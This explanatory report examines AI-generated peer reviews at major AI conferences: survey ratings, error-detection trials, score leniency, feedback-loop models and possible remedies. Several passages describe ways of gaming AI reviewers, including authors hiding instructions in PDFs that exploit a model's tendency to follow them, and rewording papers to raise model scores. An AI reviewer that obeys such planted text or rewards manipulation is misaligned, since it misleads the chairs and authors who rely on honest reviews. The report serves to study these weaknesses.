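The AI review gave no score or recommendation. In the first phase, each paper had at least two human reviews plus the AI one. A senior committee member and an area chair could read all of them when deciding which papers went on to the second phase. Those papers got more human reviews, and their authors could reply to every review, including the AI one, before the reviewers and chairs discussed the paper. AAAI promised in its *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) that people would make all the decisions.

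The AI reviews had no scores, so a lenient model couldn't raise a paper's average, but a review could still affect the decision by persuading a reviewer or chair. Of the reviewers and chairs who answered the survey, 13.8% said the AI review had changed how they evaluated or interpreted the paper. If that rate held for everyone, and each paper had two reviewers, a senior member and an area chair who reacted independently to its AI review, about 45% of papers (1 − 0.862⁴) would have had at least one person whose view changed. Many of those changes may have been small, and the survey didn't ask whether they helped or hurt the paper.

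Nobody can calculate how many decisions the AI reviews changed, because every paper got one, leaving no comparison group. Authors whose papers were rejected in the first phase had no chance to reply, so a mistaken criticism could go unanswered and count against them.

AAAI kept its exact prompts secret to make it harder for authors to tailor papers or hidden instructions to them. General tricks can still work, since rewriting ICLR papers raised the scores from two different companies' reviewing models. But in *Review Arcade*, attempts to game AI reviews significantly raised the scores of at most 35% of papers, and only in certain settings. AAAI's authors had even less to gain because the AI reviews gave no scores. Rewording a paper could have helped only if it made the review's text more favourable and a person then acted on the difference.

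### What authors and reviewers thought

The survey asked people to rate statements about a review from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). It drew 5,834 responses, and AI reviews did better than human ones on six of nine criteria. These are the five largest advantages and all three disadvantages:

| Criterion | Advantage of AI reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
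| Raising points the reader hadn't considered | +0.61 |
| Useful suggestions on presentation | +0.54 |
| Useful suggestions on research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors in the review itself | −0.22 |
| Not overemphasizing minor issues | −0.38 |

The averages are not quite a fair comparison because authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors, who have just read criticism of their own work, rate every review half a point lower than other respondents do, AI reviews come out 0.18 points ahead even when both kinds are equally good. This effect is too small to explain the AI reviews' largest advantages. Biswas and colleagues also compared the ratings separately for each group, and authors preferred AI reviews more strongly than other respondents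 did. Participation was voluntary, so people with strong feelings about AI may have answered more often.

The most common complaint in the written comments was that the AI reviews judged a paper's novelty, significance and impact poorly. The other main complaints were nitpicking and excessive length. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) reports that the latest models tend to draw their criticisms from the supplementary pages at the end of a paper, and this may be one source of the nitpicking.

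Of the respondents, 46.6% said the AI review had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% said it had missed points a person would have noticed. 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* cites a survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI reviews, so the AAAI-26 responses don't show that researchers in general want them.

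### AAAI-27

AAAI continued the pilot for its 2027 conference with a revised system. Reviewers see the AI review only after they have submitted their own, so it can't influence their first assessment. The AI review still contains no rating, and the decision after the first phase is based on the reviews and the human ratings. The AI review can affect that decision through the senior member who reads it, and later decisions through the discussion.

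A model also summarizes the reviewers' discussion for the senior members, as in AAAI's 2026 pilot. This gives AI another way to influence decisions, because a summary that presents a serious objection as a minor disagreement could help a paper even if it contains no assessment of the paper.

AAAI threatens penalties for hidden instructions to its review system and for submitting several near-identical papers that a model has reworded. It does not forbid authors to have a model reword a single paper, which is the main way of adapting to an AI reviewer. Authors can't be sure that what worked on last year's system will work on this year's. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) argues that AI scores are not stable measures of a paper's quality and that anyone who uses them should track the model's version. But a general preference for AI prose could persist across versions.

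### Are AI reviews better than good human ones?

The AAAI survey compared AI reviews with human reviews from a busy conference. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) makes a harder comparison, using 134 human reviews from a Harvard service that pays carefully chosen experts to comment on drafts before submission. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey about the service, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high.

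King and Worthington had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same 124 papers, once with the instructions the human reviewers had received and once with a special prompt and web search. GPT-5.5 then compared the reviews, and former journal editors judged a sample without knowing which a model had written. The AI reviews won by wide margins on every criterion, and their claims were about a third as likely to be incorrect as those in the human reviews.

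In *Is AI review better than human review?*, the bioinformatician Heng Li (2026) objects to both kinds of judge. He argues that AI models think alike, so one will tend to approve of another's review. The editors had not studied the papers as closely as an author or reviewer would, so in his view they couldn't assess the scientific depth of the comments.

The objection to AI judges is serious. King and Worthington used a judge from a different company, but the abstract experiments suggest that models prefer AI text regardless of which model wrote it. King and Worthington also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test the effect of style. This addresses wording, but the judge may still favor the same criticisms as the AI reviewer, since AI reviews of the same paper tend to raise the same points. The objection applies less to their check of individual claims against the manuscript,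 because whether a table contains a certain number is a matter of fact.

Heng Li is also partly right about the editors. An editor can tell that a review is clear and detailed without knowing whether its main criticism is correct, and ICML's area chairs rated longer reviews higher. But the objection doesn't apply to the 45 scientists who judged AI and human reviews one criticism at a time, and they also rated GPT-5.2 above the best human reviewers.

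He thinks authors and reviewers generally consider AI reviews worse than human ones. He cites a study in which authors preferred human reviews except on clarity and politeness. The AAAI survey, which he praises for its scale, suggests the opposite. He replies that authors at AAAI, unlike journal authors, didn't have to answer the AI review point by point, and that they would have liked it less if they had. That is plausible for a review with 30 bullet points, but nobody has tested it.

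Other comparisons of human and AI reviews of the same manuscripts have also produced conflicting results. King and Worthington cite one in which human reviewers of 119 *BMJ Open* articles raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another, two editors at a cardiology journal preferred AI reviews on five of seven criteria. The models, prompts and human reviewers all differed, so it is hard to generalize either result to a conference.

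There is more agreement that AI is good at finding errors, and Heng Li accepts this too. Human reviewers missed most of the errors in two trials cited by *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026): 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. He did not count false alarms, so a system could have done well partly by objecting to everything.

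How many errors an AI reviewer catches depends heavily on the system. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the two best reviewers caught 84.4% of one broad class of errors planted in machine learning papers, while two open models tuned for reviewing such papers caught less than 3% of all the errors. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two other open models on ICLR 2026 submissions. The models caught 12.1% of the errors, or 22.2% when the prompt told them to verify the paper. Showing them the figures lowered the share of errors they caught and raised the scores they gave.

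*Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI should help reviewers check papers and that developers should stop judging it by how closely it imitates human reviews. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) also favours dividing the work between AI and people, after finding models informative about technical errors in finance and accounting papers. AAAI's AI reviews come close to this division because they give no scores and leave the rating to people, but they still assess significance, where the system was weakest.

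### Generous scores and harsh verdicts

Most of the evidence that AI reviewers are lenient comes from scores. GPT-5.1 gave the 60 ICLR papers in the rewriting experiment an average score of 7.3, compared with 6.1 from Claude and 4.3 from human reviewers. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) cites a benchmark in which most of the twelve models rated papers higher than human reviewers did.

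By contrast, in an October 2026 study, four models reviewed 200 published articles and recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of cases, although the articles had already passed peer review. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) similarly found that three models flagged "clear errors" in most of the articles they read from eight journals. A manual check of 30 articles found that some of these flags were wrong and others trivial, and only two cases looked plausible.

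How lenient AI reviewers are therefore depends on the task. Many give high scores when asked for a conference rating, but the same kind of model can be severe when asked to recommend a decision or look for mistakes. The 75.6% figure doesn't prove that the models were harsher than people, because it has no human comparison and human reviewers often ask for major revisions too.

A harsh verdict also doesn't show that a model examined the paper well. In the October study, the models found only 17.0% to 60.5% of the flaws that the researchers had planted. If 10% of papers have a serious flaw, and a model recommends major revision or rejection for all of those and for 75.6% of the sound ones, the chance that a paper with such a verdict is flawed is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.756), or about 13%. That is only slightly higher than the 10% an editor would have assumed before seeing the verdict.

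Within a single review, the score can also fail to reflect the comments. *PaperAnchor* (2026) changed five numbers in a paper's text so that they contradicted the rest of it. More than nine in ten AI reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, but the score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. Some reviews may have repeated a wrong number in their summary without identifying it as an error, so this share is an upper limit on how many identified the problem. Either way, the score was a poor guide to whether the paper contradicted itself.

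If AI reviewers are equally harsh or equally lenient towards every paper, authors have no reason to write like a model. The October figures can't show whether the models' severity depends on how a paper is written.

### Other designs

Conferences have also tried using AI to advise reviewers or authors. The designs differ in how a model's judgment can influence the decision and in what authors can do about it:

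| Design | What the model provides | Who sees it | Can its judgment affect the decision? | Can authors adapt to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI-26 and AAAI-27 | A review without a score | Reviewers, chairs and authors | Yes, by persuading a person | Yes, but without seeing the prompts or a score |
| ICLR 2025 | Comments on a human review | The reviewer and program chairs | Only indirectly | Hardly |
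| NeurIPS 2026 | Answers to a reviewer's questions | The reviewer | Yes, through the reviewer's score | Yes, by using similar models |
| Google's Paper Assistant Tool | Comments on a draft | The authors | No | Yes, but the tool doesn't judge the submission |

At ICLR 2025, the AI commented on reviews instead of papers. For *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half of the conference's reviews to receive feedback. An hour after a reviewer submitted one of these, a system based on Claude Sonnet 3.5 checked it for vague criticism, questions the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. The system typically made three or four suggestions, which the reviewer could ignore.

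Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the effect, because the system sent no feedback on reviews that were already good. Of all 22,467 selected reviews, at least 22.4% changed, still more than twice the control group's rate. Machine learning researchers who didn't know which version was which found the revised reviews clearer and more informative. The revised reviews were also 80 words longer on average, which may explain part of that preference.

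The system had no access to the reviewer's scores and did not suggest new criticisms, so its own assessment of a paper was unlikely to influence the review. It could still tilt a review slightly in the paper's favor, because a reviewer may drop a criticism after being told that the paper already answers a question, and suggestions of this type never work against the paper. Reviewers selected for feedback were also more likely to change their scores after the authors' reply. Authors can do little to exploit this except make their answers easy to find, which also helps human readers.

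In the NeurIPS experiment of 2026, a model can influence the score much more directly. For each paper, the experiment randomly assigns a participating reviewer to work unaided, to use a chatbot freely or to use it with structured guidance. Both reviewers and authors must consent, and the area chairs who rate the reviews don't know which condition applied. Outside the experiment, NeurIPS forbids reviewers from sharing submissions with language models it hasn't approved.

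This design could fill two gaps in ICML's trial. NeurIPS provides the chatbot, so the groups' AI use may differ more than it did at ICML. NeurIPS also records every exchange, which could show whether reviewers asked the model for a verdict and then followed it. If someone also measured the AI text in the papers, the experiment could test whether AI-assisted reviewing benefits AI-assisted papers most. The results will cover only people who agreed to take part, and those who secretly paste in a chatbot's review are unlikely to volunteer for a system that records them.

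The EMNLP conference is running a survey on the usefulness and accuracy of AI reviews. The University of Texas at Austin's *Study Details* (2026) states that taking part does not affect decisions about papers. If the AI reviews serve only the survey, they can't affect those decisions either, and authors gain nothing by adapting to the reviews. Neither NeurIPS nor EMNLP had published results by early December 2026.

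### Google's Paper Assistant Tool

Google's tool ran at ICML and NeurIPS before ICLR offered it for 2027. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*. One AI agent divides a paper into sections and gives the difficult ones more computing time. Other agents check each section, and a final one merges their reports and searches the web to check whether those agents invented anything. The tool found 26 of 29 known errors in the proofs and equations of 26 papers, while a single prompt to the same model found 16.

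The tool doesn't rate or rank papers, and because only the authors see its comments, it can affect the decision only by changing the paper. ICML provided feedback on about 4,500 papers, and 733 authors answered the survey afterwards. Of these, 87.0% said their paper had become clearer, and 35.4% of those with theoretical results said the tool had found a gap that took more than an hour to fix. Far fewer authors ran new experiments. The most common benefit was therefore clearer writing, which is also where a model's stylistic preferences can influence a paper most.

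According to Andreas and colleagues, ICLR let each paper go through the tool only once, so authors couldn't resubmit a revised draft to see whether it got a better review. They could still do so with an ordinary chatbot, but *AppliedScientist* (2026) suggests that repeated revision has limits. Revising papers in response to AI reviews resolved complaints about missing evidence and unclear presentation, but it rarely changed the reviewers' opinion of novelty or significance. In a sample of 500 rejected ICLR papers, such weaknesses in the idea were the only reason for 35% of rejections and part of the reason for another 17%.

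For now, the tool advises authors, and people judge their papers separately. A reviewer who privately uses Gemini weakens that separation, because the author may have revised the paper to satisfy a similar model. Jayaram and colleagues want the tool to take on more influential roles in peer review. If a conference used it both to advise authors and to review their papers, authors could test their drafts on the same tool that would later review them.

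## Estimating how strong the loop is

If human reviewers neither reward nor punish model-like prose, an author who has a model rewrite a paper gains only from reviews in which a model sets the score. The expected gain per review is then

gain = s × e

where s is the share of reviews with an AI-set score and e is the style effect, the number of points such a review adds for the new prose. Pangram labelled 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated, and scores rose by 0.45 points in the rewriting experiment in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*. That gives 0.21 × 0.45, or about 0.09 points. If models generated every review, the gain would be 0.45.

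The 0.09-point gain is an average, and the gain varies between papers. A paper with four reviews has a 39% chance of getting no AI-generated reviews, in which case it gains nothing. It has a 41% chance of getting exactly one, which raises its mean score by 0.11 points, and a 20% chance of getting two or more.

In the model Sharma and colleagues fitted to ICLR decisions, an extra 0.09 points raises a borderline paper's chance of acceptance from 50% to about 58%. Most papers aren't borderline, so the average effect is smaller. If mean scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.2 points and a conference accepts 26% of papers, an extra 0.09 points would raise a randomly chosen paper's chance from 26% to between 28% and 29%.

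### How far to trust the inputs

The calculation assumes that AI set the score in every fully AI-generated review. Some of those reviewers chose their own score and had a model write the text, which would make 21% too high. Other reviewers may have copied a model's score and written the text themselves, which would make the figure too low. Kim and colleagues report a much smaller number from ICML's hidden phrases, which turned up in 2.9% of the roughly 34,000 reviews under the rule that allowed some AI help, though this method misses most AI use.

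The style effect is also uncertain. The 0.45 includes some invented results, and polishing papers without a review to respond to gained 0.25 points in the simulated conference. *Review Arcade* suggests an even weaker effect. In that experiment, a Qwen model reviewed and edited 984 computational linguistics papers for ten rounds. When only cosmetic edits were allowed, 36% of papers ended with a higher score and 22% with a lower one. But when the model reviewed the unedited papers again, 27% of scores rose and 28% fell, so chance explains much of the change.

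A second set of instructions, adapted from the experiment that found the 0.45, did barely better than chance. Its p-value of 0.012 was below the usual threshold of 0.05 but above the study's stricter threshold of 0.001. Even permission to fabricate results helped less than cosmetic editing. The experiment used a single, fairly small model, so results may differ for larger models.

Human reviewers may also dislike the style. If they take off h points for it, the formula becomes

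gain = s × e − (1 − s) × h

| Share of AI-set scores (s) | e = 0.25, no penalty | e = 0.45, no penalty | e = 0.45, penalty of 0.1 | e = 0.45, penalty of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.18 |
| 21% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.02 | −0.06 |
| 40% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

With s at 21%, a penalty of 0.12 points cancels the gain. Unaided reviewers at ICLR scored AI-assisted papers 0.97 points below other papers. Most of that gap probably reflects weaker science, but if even an eighth of it was a reaction to the prose, authors gained nothing on average by sounding like a model. Authors who edit out the telltale words could avoid some of the penalty. If human reviewers like the rewritten prose because it is clearer, h is negative and rewriting raises scores even at a conference without AI reviewers.

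As models take over more of the reviewing, each percentage point added to s raises the gain by (e + h)/100, where e + h is the interaction effect. This gives a rough check on the 0.09 figure. The ICLR data for 2024 and 2025 suggested an interaction of 0 to 0.2 points for AI-assisted reviews. If about half of all reviews are AI-assisted, as at ICLR 2026, their use adds 0 to 0.1 points to an author's gain from the style, and 0.09 is near the top of that range. ICML's trial, which found almost no difference in scores between its two rules, is compatible with a gain this small.

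### Selection over several rounds

A small advantage could still matter if it accumulates. Suppose that a share p of submissions has the model-like style and is accepted at rate a, while the rest are accepted at rate b. The style's share among accepted papers is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

With p = 30%, a = 28% and b = 26%, the result is 0.084 / (0.084 + 0.182), or 31.6%. These rates are illustrative, but the gap of two percentage points between a and b is close to what the 0.09 estimate implies.

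The style's share of the next round's submissions depends on how authors respond. If they ignore which papers were accepted, the share stays at 30%. If they copy the mix of styles among accepted papers, it rises to 31.6%. The last column of the table assumes that authors copy accepted papers and that, in each round, 10% of those still without the style adopt it after using an AI reviewer to revise their drafts. All three columns show the style's share of submissions and keep the ratio of a to b constant.

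| Round | Authors don't react | Authors copy accepted papers | They also revise against a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | 31.6% | 38.4% |
| 3 | 30% | 33.2% | 46.2% |
| 4 | 30% | 34.9% | 53.2% |
| 5 | 30% | 36.6% | 59.5% |
| 6 | 30% | 38.3% | 65.2% |

Selection spreads the style slowly, taking twelve years to reach half of all submissions with one round a year and perfect imitation. Direct adoption is much faster and hardly depends on selection. If 10% still adopted the style each round but acceptance rates were equal, the share would still reach 58.7% by round 6. A rapid spread of AI prose is therefore poor evidence of a feedback loop, since authors who only want to save time would produce nearly the same curve.

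The advantage also disappears as the style spreads. The conference in this example accepts 26.6% of papers. If it has a fixed number of places and everyone adopts the style, each author's chance returns to 26.6%. Authors then can't safely drop the style, because anyone who returned to plain prose would have a lower chance of acceptance than the rest.

### Do authors adapt, and do models learn from AI reviews?

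The 10% is invented, because nobody has measured how many authors revise their papers to please AI reviewers. The best evidence that AI feedback changes how authors behave comes from a randomized experiment in 2024, reported in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers emailed authors AI feedback on about half of 31,020 preprints. Those authors posted 12.55% more revised versions in the following month than the control group did. Revisions were rare, so this amounts to one extra revision per 200 papers.

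The experiment also affected later papers. Among authors who had shown little sign of AI use before, the estimated AI share of abstracts over the next year was 15.0%, compared with 14.2% in the control group. The effect was clearest for authors outside English-speaking countries and for early-career authors.

AI feedback leads some authors to write with AI, but this is only part of the loop. The feedback had no influence on acceptance, so authors had no score to improve. Their surface edits also hardly differed from the control group's, and an attempt to match a style that a model rates highly should show up there. The control group received no email, so part of the effect may have come from the reminder that a preprint could be improved.

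Authors who hide instructions in their PDFs are adapting to AI reviewers, but they exploit a model's tendency to follow instructions rather than its tendency to rate certain styles of prose more highly.

There is no direct evidence yet that AI-written reviews have changed the preferences of the models reviewers use. Ho and colleagues showed in a laboratory setting that training on generated reviews narrows the range of a small model's ratings, but nobody has traced such an effect in a commercial model. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, found strong evidence that AI has increased the production of papers and reviews and that authors can manipulate AI reviewers. It found much less evidence on how authors respond to new rules, or on whether today's papers and reviews shape later AI systems. To prove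 that they do, researchers would have to follow particular texts into a later system and show that the texts changed its behaviour.

### What published models predict

Economists have modeled the same problem, and the model closest to this loop predicts the opposite, that AI reviews lead authors to polish less. In Hakobyan (2026), *Buying the Right to Monitor*, authors choose how much to polish, and reviewers choose whether to decline, read the paper or submit an AI report without reading it. Once AI reports look plausible enough, people who would have declined accept and submit one. In the baseline example, the share of reviewers who really evaluate the paper drops abruptly from 100% to 12.5%. Polishing then benefits authors less, so they waste less effort on it and are better off, while editors learn less from the reviews.

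The result assumes that an AI report is pure noise, unaffected by the paper, but AI scores did change with the prose in the experiments with rewritten and polished papers. If m is the share of reviewers who read the paper, β is the effect of polish on their scores and β′ is its effect on AI scores, the return to polish is mβ + (1 − m)β′. As m falls, this return falls if β′ is smaller than β, as Hakobyan assumes, and rises if β′ is larger. So the disagreement again depends on the interaction effect.

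Another line of work treats writing as a signal that fails once it becomes easy to produce. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before language models, tailoring a proposal to the job one standard deviation better helped a worker as much as bidding $26 less. Afterwards, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply. In a simulation without this signal, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

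Employers in the simulation lost almost nothing because wages also fell. A journal that publishes weaker papers has no similar saving to offset the loss. But journals can still rely on reviews, whereas a freelancer's visible record explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

Research on *algorithmic monoculture*, where many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, is relevant to reviewers who share a model. In an example from Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), two firms hiring from the same pool choose candidates A and B if one uses the algorithm's ranking and the other its own, but A and C if both use the algorithm. Sharing the algorithm can make hiring worse overall even if it is more accurate than each firm's own judgment. By contrast, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring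 market and concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare there. Neither result carries over directly to peer review, because reviewers judge the same paper instead of competing for different ones, and the quality of the decision depends on their not making the same errors.

Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models shared errors about findings rather than about prose. An AI referee accepts all papers that agree with its own answer to a research question, but only some of those that disagree. If careful papers are right 80% of the time and nobody filters the papers, most will be right as long as fewer than 37.5% repeat the AI's wrong answer. If the referee rejects half of the papers that disagree with it, that limit drops to 16.7%. If it rejects more than three-quarters of them, most accepted papers will give its wrong answer even when no author uses AI.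 The model assumes that the referee is equally hard to persuade whether the dissenting paper is right or wrong. This assumption is pessimistic for a tool that can check proofs or run code.

Other models predict trouble without assuming any preference for AI prose. In *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, Bergstrom and Gross (2026) describe a loop between workload and accuracy. More submissions force editors to use overworked or less qualified reviewers, whose judgments are noisier, so researchers with weaker papers see a better chance of acceptance and submit too. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, finds that when research takes little enough effort to produce, weaker researchers can imitate stronger ones so easily that the amount of verified knowledge stops growing or falls, even if editors respond as well as they can. *Certification under Cheap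 Generation* (2026) finds that the system can also collapse suddenly once papers become easy enough to produce, though making them easier to produce does not always cause a collapse.

Submissions to ICLR almost tripled in a year, so this workload loop may be a bigger danger than the style loop. It also strengthens the style loop if overloaded reviewers turn to AI, because each ten-percentage-point increase in s would raise the gain from rewriting by about 0.045 points.

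The models have conflicting implications for remedies. Hakobyan recommends that journals with many AI-written reports detect and discard them and accept *more* papers. Detection makes polishing worthwhile again, and the higher acceptance rate offsets the added effort for authors. But Hakobyan's model holds the number of submissions fixed. In Bergstrom and Gross's model, authors submit whenever their chance of acceptance makes it worthwhile, so better odds would attract more papers and add to the workload.

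### What venues can do

Conferences and journals can reduce the share of AI-set scores, reduce the style effect or find out how large the two are:

| Measure | What it changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep AI scores out of decisions | Lowers s | People must do all the scoring, and private AI use continues |
| Use several different models | Removes biases that only one model has | Scores depend on which model a paper gets |
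| Test a tool on reworded papers before use | Lowers e, if the venue rejects tools that fail | Human reviewers must score the papers too, and every update needs a new test |
| Check claims and code | Gives prose less weight | False alarms, computing time and papers with nothing to run |
| Limit submissions | Lowers s by reducing the workload | Good papers and newcomers are shut out |
| Audit the interaction every year | Measures e + h | Results come too late for that year's authors |

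Keeping AI scores out of decisions is the most direct way to weaken the loop, and conferences fully control this for their own tools. AAAI's AI reviews give no score. EMNLP goes further and, according to Baumann and colleagues, shows its AI reviews only to authors, after the rebuttal period. Under either design, reviewers can still privately ask a chatbot for a score. If a venue halved the share of AI-set scores from 21%, the gain from rewriting would fall from 0.09 to about 0.05 points.

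Rewriting papers raised their scores from two companies' models, so averaging the models' scores would leave most of the increase in place. Using several models would also make a paper's score depend on which ones happened to review it, unless the venue corrected for how lenient each model is.

Testing a tool is cheap by comparison. Two AI scores for an unchanged paper differ by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so a test with 190 papers would measure the average effect of rewording to within about 0.1 points. At $0.25 per rewrite and up to $1 per AI review, the rewrites and AI reviews would cost less than $500. Having people score both versions would cost more, since it takes at least 380 human reviews, but without them the venue can't tell whether the tool rates AI prose higher because it is AI prose or because it is clearer. Baumann and colleagues also want venues to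 publish their prompts and model versions so that outsiders can run such tests, though this would help authors who want to game the tool.

Checking claims and code does the most to make style irrelevant, because a program gives the same output however well the paper describes it. The tools still need supervision. Baumann and colleagues cite false positive rates as high as 35% for systems that look for errors in papers, and the models that Alharbi tested described figures they had not been given. A venue that relied heavily on such checks would also favour research that comes with code over theory or fieldwork.

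Limits on submissions work only if they are tight enough to reduce the workload, and tight limits exclude good research. Submission fees would discourage authors from submitting papers that are unlikely to be accepted, but Bergstrom and Gross warn that fees favour authors at rich institutions and may drive strong authors to competing journals. They suggest paying reviewers instead, which would let journals recruit more good reviewers as submissions grow. But someone has to fund the payments, and reviewers who now review out of duty may feel insulted by them.

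*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) proposes letting everyone submit but sorting short summaries first, with twenty researchers ranking each summary against others. In its simulation, papers that rank between the top 3% and the top 10% in quality are still accepted 90.5% of the time if these quick judgments are twice as noisy as a full review. Nobody has measured how noisy they are. The proposal could also strengthen the style loop. A researcher with ten summaries to rank in an hour might well use a model, and models strongly preferred AI text when they chose between abstracts. A short summary also offers little to judge besides its wording.

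A yearly audit would repeat Sharma and colleagues' comparison of reviews of the same paper. Their 405 AI-assisted papers were too few to detect a bonus of 0.1 points. ICLR 2026 had about 1,750 papers with more than half AI text, and roughly 1,070 of them should have received at least one fully AI-generated review. If scores vary as much as assumed for the earlier years, this larger sample would narrow the margin of error to about 0.09 points either way. Pangram has already published the labels and ICLR the scores, so the audit would take an analyst a few days, though the analyst would still have to compare papers of similar quality.
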